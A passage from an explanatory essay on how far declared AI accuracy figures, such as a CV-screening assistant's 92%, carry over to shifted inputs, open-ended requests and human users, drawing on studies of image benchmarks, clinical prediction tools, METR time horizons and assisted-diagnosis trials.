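There is a mathematical limit on how much any shift can change the error rate. It uses the total variation distance between two distributions P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. For a fixed system f, "f gives the wrong answer" is one such event, consisting of all the pairs (x, y) for which f(x) ≠ y. Its probability under P is the error rate in the test, and its probability under Q is the error rate in use. The difference between these two probabilities cannot be greater than the largest difference for any event, so:

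|error under P − error under Q| ≤ TV(P, Q)

At the hospital, the share of career changers rose from 10% to 50%. If each group's CVs are otherwise the same as in the test, the distance is 0.4. The bound therefore allows the error rate to change by up to 40 points, so accuracy could be anywhere from 52% to 100%. Actual accuracy was 80%. In the disease example, moving from 50% to 1% prevalence is a distance of 0.49, but accuracy changes by only 2.5 points. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, call bounds of this kind loose because they limit how much accuracy can change without predicting what it will be.

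The distance is also unknown. Its definition includes events that involve the correct answers, so estimating it takes labelled cases from the new setting, and anyone who has those can measure accuracy directly. The inputs alone are often enough to show that the distance is close to its maximum. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network to recognise which hospital system a chest X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of the images from one system and 99.98% of those from another. The event "the network picks the first system" therefore has a probability near 1 for images from the first system and near 0 for images from the second, so the distance is at least 0.999. At that distance, a diagnostic program could be perfect at one hospital and wrong about almost every patient at the other without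 violating the bound. CVs from two cities would probably be about as easy to tell apart, because they list local schools and employers.

### Why new CVs without verdicts are not enough

A new employer can usually supply plenty of applications but few agreed verdicts. The software company can't work out the assistant's accuracy from the applications alone, and a simplified assistant shows why.

Suppose this assistant invites everyone who holds a certain certificate. Of 1,000 test applicants, 500 are suitable, and 450 of those hold the certificate. Of the 500 who are unsuitable, 150 hold it. The assistant is right about 450 suitable people and 350 unsuitable ones, so its accuracy is 80%. A new employer sends 1,000 applications, and only 360 applicants hold the certificate. There are at least two explanations:

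- Covariate shift: fewer people hold the certificate, but it means what it did before. In the test, 75% of holders were suitable and 87.5% of the others were unsuitable. The assistant will be right about 270 of the 360 holders and 560 of the other 640, an accuracy of 83%.
- Label shift: fewer applicants are suitable. If only 100 are, and the certificate is as common as before within each group, then 90 suitable and 270 unsuitable people hold it, which again makes 360. The assistant will be right about 90 suitable and 630 unsuitable people, an accuracy of 72%.

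The applications are the same in both cases, so reading more of them would not help. Garg and colleagues prove this more generally. Someone who knows the test distribution and the new inputs perfectly still cannot determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on those inputs unless their assumptions about the shift leave only one possible p(y|x) in the new setting. If two are possible, some classifier has a different accuracy under each.

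Methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled data therefore all rely on an assumption, stated or not. Garg and colleagues propose one called average thresholded confidence, which uses a classifier's confidence in each answer. The developer sets a confidence threshold so that the share of test cases above it equals the test accuracy. The estimated accuracy in a new setting is the share of new cases above the same threshold. If 92% of the test CVs exceed it but only 84% of a new employer's do, the estimate is 84%. On a range of image and language datasets, these estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. But if the job stops requiring a licence and the CVs look the same, the assistant's confidence does not change, and the estimate stays at 92% however many verdicts are now wrong.

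Choosing the right assumption takes knowledge of recruitment as well as statistics. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that neither a dataset's size nor its demographic balance can establish that it represents the setting of use. They also point out that employers observe job performance mainly for the people they hired. Even an employer with years of good records may therefore know little about the kind of applicant it used to reject.

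The direct solution is to label some local cases. If the hospital's recruiters labeled 200 of their own applications and the assistant agreed on 160, the estimate would be 80%, give or take 5.5 points, which is a wide interval but still excludes 92%.

### How declared figures have held up

The clearest evidence on small shifts comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two benchmarks in which a program names the object in a picture. They used the original image sources and repeated the selection and labelling steps as closely as they could. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 83% to 72%. The new ImageNet test set had 10,000 images, so sampling error explains at most about one point of that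 drop.

The researchers concluded that scores dropped because the new images were slightly harder, not because developers had been tuning their models to the old test sets for almost a decade. If tuning had caused the drop, the newest models, which had been tuned the most, should have lost the most, but they tended to lose the least. When the researchers kept only the easiest images from their candidate pool, they recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly. A difference in how they selected images, which they had taken care to avoid, had lowered scores by 11 points.

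Zech and colleagues found larger problems with a bigger change of setting. They trained networks to detect pneumonia in 158,323 X-rays from three hospital systems, and measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained on two of the systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health, scored 0.931 on new images from the same two and 0.815 on images from the third, in Indiana. (Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the second figure could be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.89.)

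The 0.931 was itself misleading. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health, so ranking patients by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the model on each system separately, it scored only 0.805 and 0.733. A provider that pools test CVs from a prestigious firm and a struggling one could inflate its figure in the same way, if the assistant learns to recognise which firm each application was for.

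Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its first sepsis model. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. It caught a third of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alarms were correct. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, much of the gap came from the labels. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician acted. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded warnings that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it measured performance on an easier task that was less useful to doctors.

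Later studies found similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the first model, covering 11 sites and 922,754 patients. The pooled AUC was 0.65, and individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below the range Epic had reported. Epic's end-of-life index also scored lower than reported, at 0.76 against 0.89, but its patient deterioration index scored 0.79 against a reported 0.80.

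The second sepsis model did even better. Epic reported 0.83 to 0.86, and Wong and colleagues found 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 at their four health systems. Each health system had tuned the model on its own past patients before using it, which probably helped. Vendors' figures are therefore not always too high, but a hospital could not have told from the figures alone which of these tools would perform as well as reported.

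### Language models, later data and other users

Recent evidence is mixed on whether language models' much broader training helps them perform better than these medical models when inputs change. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on material from different years. When asked which papers a scientific passage cites, the models scored lower on more recent passages, but when asked questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020, they scored higher on more recent articles. Because the same models' scores moved in opposite directions on the two tasks, a provider cannot just subtract a few points for every year that has passed.

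The researchers then tested 19 open models on 12 datasets, including patents, court decisions, medical abstracts and software vulnerabilities. They used each model's score on one year's data to predict its score on a later year's, and the errors grew steadily with the gap between the years. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the error in predicting the next month's score more than doubled when the evidence was twelve months old instead of one. Predicting from the most recent year alone, instead of from an average over all past years, cut the typical error by about a third. For the CV assistant, this means the year people wrote the test CVs matters as well as the date of the test. A figure based on applications from 2019 to 2026 may predict performance on 2027 applications less well than one based on 2026 alone.

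Prior and colleagues studied concept shift directly, with 312 questions on German statutes that lawmakers had amended. On their own, models did very badly on changes made after their training data ended. Web search improved results inconsistently and led models to apply the current law to older cases governed by the previous version. Retrieving only the version in force on the date of the facts worked most reliably. Because Prior and colleagues chose provisions whose amendments alter the answer, their results show how models do where the law has changed, not how often ordinary legal questions involve such a change.

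Differences between users are harder to measure. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) took requests that people had sent to OpenAI's models and sorted them by month, type of user and location. They trained one copy of a small open model on requests from the group they would test, and another on requests from a different group or an earlier period. GPT-4o then judged which copy gave the better answer. The second copy lost 44% of comparisons and won 37% when its training requests came from an earlier period. It lost 88% and won 2% when they came from a different type of user, and lost 88% and won 1% when they came from a different location.

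The paper's summary of these results, a "73% average loss", is easy to misread as a fall in accuracy. A copy that is slightly worse on every request could lose nearly every comparison and still give acceptable answers. The models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, and a large general-purpose model may be less sensitive. Seegmiller and Preum also kept only English requests, so the software company cannot learn from their results what happens when CVs arrive in Polish.

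How different the inputs look can be a poor guide to the effect of a shift. On the main measure of similarity, requests from different user groups were slightly more alike than requests from different periods, yet the mismatched copy lost twice as often across user groups as across periods. This is partly because both copies in the comparisons over time had learned from some of the same early months.

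### Rankings carry over better than levels

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on its original test against its accuracy after a shift. In many datasets the points lay almost exactly on a straight line, once the researchers had stretched the scale near 0% and 100%. For 219 models on the original and rebuilt ImageNet tests, the line explained 99.6% of the variation. It explained 98.4% for 162 models that classified satellite images, which were tested on images from later years and scored on the region where they did worst. Old and new kinds of model fell on the same lines, which suggests that improving the score on the original test usually raises accuracy after a shift too.

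This supports using a test to rank models, but the scores themselves changed on the new images. On ImageNet, Recht and colleagues found that accuracy on the new images was roughly 1.11 times accuracy on the original test, minus 20.2 percentage points. A model that scored 80% on the original test would get about 69% on the new images, and one that scored 70% would get about 57.5%. The researchers could calculate these numbers only because they had labelled the new images, and the CIFAR-10 numbers were quite different (1.69 and 72.7).

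Sometimes even the ranking of models doesn't hold on new inputs. The Camelyon17 dataset tests whether models can spot tumours in tissue samples, which hospitals stain and photograph differently. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on samples from the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% on samples from a new one. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the spread. The correlation between accuracy on the original and new inputs was also weak for some artificial distortions, such as random noise added to pictures.

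A strong correlation across all models also helps less in choosing between close competitors. In the examples that Recht and colleagues list, the ImageNet models scored from 35% to 83% on the original test, and almost any test would separate the lowest from the highest. But the model in first place fell to third on the new images, and the fourth-place model, which had been less than half a point behind it, rose to first. Thomas and colleagues found similar reversals over time between language models, including between different sizes of the same model.

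The correlations come from models that took the same test, but the AI Act lets each provider choose its own test cases. If one CV assistant is declared at 92% and another at 85%, the figures may differ only because the first provider collected easier CVs. An employer choosing between them therefore can't assume that the first will still do better on the applications it receives.

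## Can one figure describe open-ended work?

The 92% covers only the assistant's invite-or-reject verdicts, not the other requests recruiters can type to it. To declare one figure for all this work, the company would have to know which requests recruiters will make, what counts as a good answer, and how much weight to give each kind of request.

### Which requests will people make?

Expected accuracy is an average over requests. If P(x) is the probability that the next request is x, and a(x) is the chance that the assistant answers x well, then expected accuracy is the sum of P(x)a(x) over all possible requests. The company can always write down some P. For example, it could invent 50 requests, give each a probability of 2%, and calculate a percentage.

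Mukundan and colleagues argue that such a percentage does not indicate how a model will perform in future use unless the company has evidence that future requests will follow P. That evidence is hard to get for open-ended conversation, because what people type may depend on their own choices, the model's earlier answers, the screen design and the surrounding workflow, and past conversations alone do not show what process will produce future ones.

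An assistant's answers affect what users ask next, so a new version's overall accuracy can change even if it is no better or worse at any kind of request. Suppose 1,000 recruiters each ask an assistant for a summary of a CV, and 100 of them then ask about gaps in the person's employment. The assistant gets 95% of the summaries and 70% of the follow-up questions right, which makes 1,020 good answers out of 1,100, or 92.7%. The company then releases a version that writes shorter summaries, and 500 recruiters ask the follow-up question. The assistant's accuracy on each kind of request is unchanged, but its overall accuracy falls to 1,300 out of 1,500, or 86.7%. If the company had used the old version's logs to estimate how often users would make each kind of request, it would have overestimated the new version's overall accuracy.

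A company with a year of logs can draw real requests from them at random, have people grade the answers, and report the result. This works when the workflow is narrow, and Mukundan and colleagues concede that a bounded workflow may permit "a defensible distributional model". The invite-or-reject recommendation is a good candidate. People apply for jobs for reasons that have little to do with the assistant's earlier recommendations, every application goes through the same steps, and the company can check whether last year's logs would have predicted this year's results. The mix of applicants may still shift, but the company can measure that.

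Logs are much weaker evidence for the text box. They contain only what people asked an earlier version, and recruiters may have stopped asking for things it did badly. They also come from existing customers, and other groups of users can make quite different requests. A new product has no logs, except any from a pilot, when the provider must state what performance a buyer can expect.

Taken to its limit, the argument would rule out all forecasting, because no sample of past cases can prove what the next will be. It is more useful as a reason to require the company to explain which population its test represents and why future requests should resemble it. The company can probably do this for CV verdicts, and perhaps for summaries that recruiters generate by pressing a button. It would struggle to do so for requests typed into a blank text box, for which Mukundan and colleagues recommend narrower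 claims based on tested scenarios.

### What counts as a good answer?

Suppose the assistant summarises a career and leaves out a two-year gap. One recruiter may call this a serious omission, while another may think the gap is none of the employer's business. Before the company can count good summaries, it needs a rubric (a set of written marking rules) and someone to apply it.

Doctors face the same problem with summaries of patient records. In a 2025 study by Williams and colleagues, which Mukundan and colleagues describe, GPT-4 summarised 100 emergency department visits. The researchers found hallucinations (statements the record did not support) in 42% of the summaries and clinically relevant omissions in 47%, but judged the average potential for harm to be low.

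These results could support very different declared figures. GPT-4 scored 58% if a good summary is one without hallucinations, and 53% if it is one without relevant omissions. If a good summary must be free of both, the score was between 11% and 53%, depending on how often both faults occurred in the same summary. A rubric that counted only errors likely to injure a patient might give a much higher score than any of these.

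The severity of an error is also hard to judge from the text. Mukundan and colleagues describe a summary that changes "possible drug reaction" to "drug allergy". Only a couple of words differ, but a doctor may now treat a suspicion as an established fact. In a study of hospital inpatients by Williams and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo's summaries were more concise and coherent than physicians' summaries, but less comprehensive and with more errors. Whether the model or the physicians did better depends on how much a reader values brevity.

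OpenAI released both models in 2023, so these error rates should not be taken as estimates for current models. In a more recent study, which Mukundan and colleagues date to 2026, Draelos and colleagues had physicians assess four chatbots' answers to the same 222 medical questions from patients, 888 answers in all. Depending on the chatbot, between 5% and 13% of the answers were unsafe, meaning that they could harm someone who acted on them.

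A provider should not use this result to claim that its chatbot is "95% safe". The study was a red-teaming exercise, a deliberate search for failures, so it does not estimate how often unsafe advice occurs in routine use. Under the marking rule, an answer can also be too vague to help anyone and still not count as unsafe.

The same model can get very different scores on repeated attempts at a task, even when the task has a known correct answer. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the same assignment 20 times. The assignment, taken from a 2016 competition for statisticians, was to write a program that estimates the effect of a treatment in each of 7,700 datasets. The competition's organisers had simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true effects.

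Three of the 20 programs failed to run, and eight had errors comparable to those of middle-ranking expert entries in the original competition. The model therefore scores 85% if a program only has to run, and 40% if it has to match those entries. Two of the working programs were wrong by more than 100 billion standard deviations, in a field where 0.8 counts as a large effect. These two account for nearly all of the average error across the 17 working programs, which is about 19.5 billion standard deviations.

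This was one model on one task, and statisticians who choose to enter a competition set a high standard. A pass rate also counts all failures equally, though smaller errors may be more worrying. A user would notice a result that was wrong by 100 billion standard deviations, but one that was wrong by two or three could pass for a real finding.

Newer models still fall short of a high enough standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of general capabilities. An employer with a lower standard might have accepted some of the same work.

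A detailed rubric makes graders more consistent, as Anand found with AI judges, but this is partly because whoever wrote the rubric has already decided the disputed points. If the software company's rubric requires every summary to mention gaps of more than six months, graders will mostly agree and the score will be stable. An employer that considers such gaps irrelevant would then be relying on a score for summaries it does not want.

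### How much does each task count?

Suppose the company has chosen a population and a rubric for each task, and an employer is comparing two assistants. Assistant A judges 95% of CVs correctly and handles 60% of typed requests well. Assistant B scores 80% on both.

| | CV verdicts | Typed requests | Average, equal weights | Average, 80% CV verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | 88% |
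| Assistant B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

B scores higher if both tasks count equally, and A scores higher if CV verdicts make up 80% of the work. They tie at four-sevenths, or about 57%. A is the better choice for an employer whose recruiters hardly use the text box, and B for one whose recruiters type requests all day, but neither employer can tell this from the averages alone.

Often nobody has chosen the weights on purpose. If a benchmark has 500 questions on one task and 100 on another, and every question counts equally, the first task has five times the weight of the second, perhaps only because its questions were easier to write.

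Publishing a separate score for each task avoids the problem when there are two tasks, but it becomes impractical for a general-purpose model that people use for thousands. Another approach is to find a property that all tasks share, use it as a scale, and measure how far along that scale a model can go.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known attempt to describe open-ended work with one figure comes from METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

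Until the spring of 2026, METR's method used 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR paid professionals to attempt the tasks, timed them, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), this produced no usable time for 29% of the tasks, so METR used an expert's estimate for those. Each AI model then attempted every task several times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

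METR fits a curve to the results. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, gives a formula that can be written as:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, p(t) is the model's predicted chance of success, and β controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For a model with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, it is about 71 minutes. The same formula would put the 99% horizon at about 20 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because estimating them would require many more very short tasks and the results would depend too heavily on the method.

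METR also weights the tasks in its fit. It groups similar tasks into families and gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a task on its own, instead of 16 times. Nguyen and Fithian, who use several weighting schemes to compare statistical models, describe choosing weights as choosing which distribution of problems to average over.

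A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the model works. Models usually finish much faster. Another common misreading is that the model has an even chance of success on every two-hour task, when its chances can vary widely from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who needs only the tasks it always fails would find the model useless.

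### Latest values and error bars

Horizons have grown quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warned in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* against taking the 12 hours literally, because the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks took people at least 16 hours, and METR now labels measurements above that length on these tasks unreliable.

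*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's next set of measurements, for which METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

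### How much depends on the method?

A few tasks can change a model's horizon substantially. About 15% of the older tasks were public, and when METR left these out, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR treats the high scores as legitimate in its analysis. If that is right, neither horizon is wrong, and they differ only because they average over different tasks.

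The shape of the fitted curve also means that a model's 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. METR took the results of Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the curve slope gently, which keeps the predicted success rate high for very long tasks. Without those failures, the curve can fall more steeply and cross 50% sooner.

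METR tried about ten other ways to fit the curve. For recent models, the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR responds to concerns about such choices by saying that the results generally stay inside the published intervals and that task selection is a larger source of uncertainty. This is fair, but it is not very reassuring when an interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because a buyer would want to know whether a model can handle an afternoon's work or more than a week's.

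The human times are uncertain as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The times for the longest tasks are probably too high, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. One correction for this would lower the time horizons of leading models by around 30%, though METR cannot rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

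Another correction has the opposite effect. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all task lengths by the same amount changes every model's horizon by the same factor and doesn't affect the growth rate. The trend could still be biased if METR had given harder tasks to stronger professionals, but the analyst lacked the data to test this.

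Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on the scale represent equal progress. They used the results of 26 AI models to estimate how difficult each task was for AI, and compared this with how long people took. Difficulty generally rose with human time, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

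They do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, and they found that the time a task takes humans predicts difficulty well across METR's software tasks as a whole. But they also cite two attempts to extend the idea, one to questions about videos and another to a broad range of economically relevant tasks, in which human time predicted AI success poorly. In such fields a time horizon may mean little, even when calculated carefully.

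### From test tasks to real work

METR's older tasks had clear instructions, and a program could check the results. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's daily work, since most jobs are messier and depend on knowledge of people and projects. It compares the horizon to what a new employee or freelancer without that knowledge could do.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is very large. At an 80% success rate, the METR horizons he uses are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from how Naam estimated the METR horizons, which he converted from the models' scores on Epoch's capabilities index. The companies may also have measured the length and success of tasks differently from METR. But OpenAI has reported that its models do worse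 on real tasks from employees than on METR's original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

METR's November update included work that requires judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers graded them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have reached "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had to rely on human graders and their standards for this work, as the emergency-department study did. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

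A time horizon would give the software company little basis for predicting how well its assistant judges CVs. Suppose its general-purpose model has a horizon of 12 hours and β = 0.6, and a recruiter needs three minutes to judge a CV. The formula then predicts success on about 96% of three-minute tasks. But METR fitted the curve to software tasks, and there is little reason to think that reading time is what makes a CV difficult. The assistant misjudges career changers' CVs far more often than others, though they may take no longer to read.

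## Does a model's score carry over to the people who use it?

The 92% is based on the assistant's own recommendations, but a recruiter decides whom to invite. The recruiter may overrule a correct recommendation, accept a wrong one, or type a question that leaves out something the model needs to know. A performance figure could therefore describe at least three things. Model-alone accuracy is how often the model is right when it receives the whole case and nobody alters its answer. Assisted accuracy is how often a person using the model makes the right decision. The change in outcome is how much better or worse people do with the model than similar people do without it. A provider can measure model-alone accuracy with a test set and a computer. Measuring assisted accuracy requires real users, and measuring a change in outcome also requires a comparison group.

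### An experiment with the public

The largest gap between these figures comes from a medical experiment. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave them written scenarios in which they were to imagine being ill at home. Participants chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had drafted ten scenarios about common conditions and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had listed the conditions relevant to each scenario.

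The researchers assigned participants at random to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 answers.

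When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of people using a model, but the groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action.

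The scoring may exaggerate the 60-point gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so longer answers had a better chance, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models named more when working alone, part of the gap comes from their longer lists. Scoring the course of action avoids this problem because every answer had to be one of five options. The gap there was only about 12 points, and for Llama 3 it could have been chance. But deciding what to do, such as resting in bed or calling an ambulance, is arguably more important than naming the condition, and most participants got it wrong with or without a model.

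### Where the right answers were lost

Some of the loss happened before the models answered. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

Without the full text, the models made worse suggestions. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. These average about 69%, which is 26 points below the models' average on their own. Missing information does not explain all of the drop, because the models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark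 room.

The larger loss came afterwards, when participants chose their final answers. A relevant condition appeared in about 69% of conversations but in fewer than 34.5% of final answers, so at most about half of the people who saw a correct suggestion went on to use one. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation. Only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' lists, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in participants' final answers, so participants were hardly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions. More medical knowledge in the model would not have helped much at this point, because the right condition was usually already on the screen, but fewer wrong suggestions might have helped.

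### Exam questions and simulated users

Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests could predict these failures. The first used 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams, on conditions relevant to the ten scenarios. The models mostly reached the usual pass mark of 60%, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered the scenario correctly.

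In the other test, GPT-4o replaced the participants, playing a patient with no medical knowledge who consulted each of the three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations, far more often than real people did. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients were right about the course of action or all ten were wrong. When simulated patients did ten points better on one scenario than on another, real users did only about three points better on average. For naming conditions, the simulated results had no relationship to the real ones.

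GPT-4o dates from 2024, but newer and larger comparisons have found similar problems outside medicine. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, and compared them with 31 models in the same role. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave complete information early, rarely seemed unsure, and adapted to the agent's mistakes without objecting. Agents succeeded more often with them than with real people. On a scale from 0 to 100 for resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at playing a customer.

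*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones, so a provider cannot correct for the difference by subtracting a few points. Changing the model that played the user moved the success rate by up to nine points, and the simulations matched speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least well. A score from simulated users is still a model-alone figure, because both sides of the conversation are models. Simulated users can help a company find faults early, but they cannot replace a test with recruiters.

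### When assistance helps

People sometimes use a good model well. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 68 students at Marburg University in Germany into two equal groups and gave them three written cases of diseases that affect the joints and immune system. Both groups could use websites and books, and one could also use GPT-4o. The students with the model put the right diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% for the others. They also did better than the model alone, which was right 71.6% of the time.

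The researchers' counts of misplaced trust show how the students outperformed the model. The 34 students with the model made 102 diagnoses between them. The model's advice was right for 73 of these, but the students got eight of them wrong. It was wrong for the other 29, and the totals imply that the students still got 14 of them right. Overall, the students got six more diagnoses right than the model did.

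In general, if m is the model's accuracy, k is the share of cases with correct advice in which the user ends up right, and r is the same share for cases with wrong advice, then:

assisted accuracy = m × k + (1 − m) × r

For the students, m was 73/102, k was 65/73 and r was 14/29, which gives an assisted accuracy of 79/102, or 77.5%. For the CV assistant, m is 0.92 if the declared figure holds. Suppose a recruiter corrects half of its wrong verdicts but also overrules one in ten of its correct ones. Assisted accuracy is then 0.92 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.5, or 86.8%, which is lower than the assistant's accuracy alone. To do better than the assistant, this recruiter would have to overrule fewer than one in 23 correct verdicts. When a model is already right most of the time, human review improves accuracy less and can easily reduce it.

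The same pattern appears with specialists. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult kidney cases to 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists. Doctors in the assisted group first gave their own answer, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise it. They included the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for doctors without the model, but GPT-5 alone managed 77.1%. In 178 cases the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, and the doctors corrected only 85 of them. (Before seeing any suggestion, the assisted group had scored just 25.4%. They may have been slightly weaker than the control group by chance, or have tried less hard because they knew help was coming.)

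Other trials with doctors fall between these results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 92 doctors answered open questions about what to do next for a patient, and those with GPT-4 scored about as well as GPT-4 alone. Bentegeac and colleagues also describe a trial by Everett and colleagues in which two ways of working with a model raised diagnostic accuracy, and an earlier one by Goh's group in which access to a model made no significant difference to diagnosis. The trials used different scoring, so the table's figures are best compared within each row.

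| Trial | Without the model | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatology, 68 students | 32.4% | 77.5% | 71.6% |
| Kidney disease, 97 doctors | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
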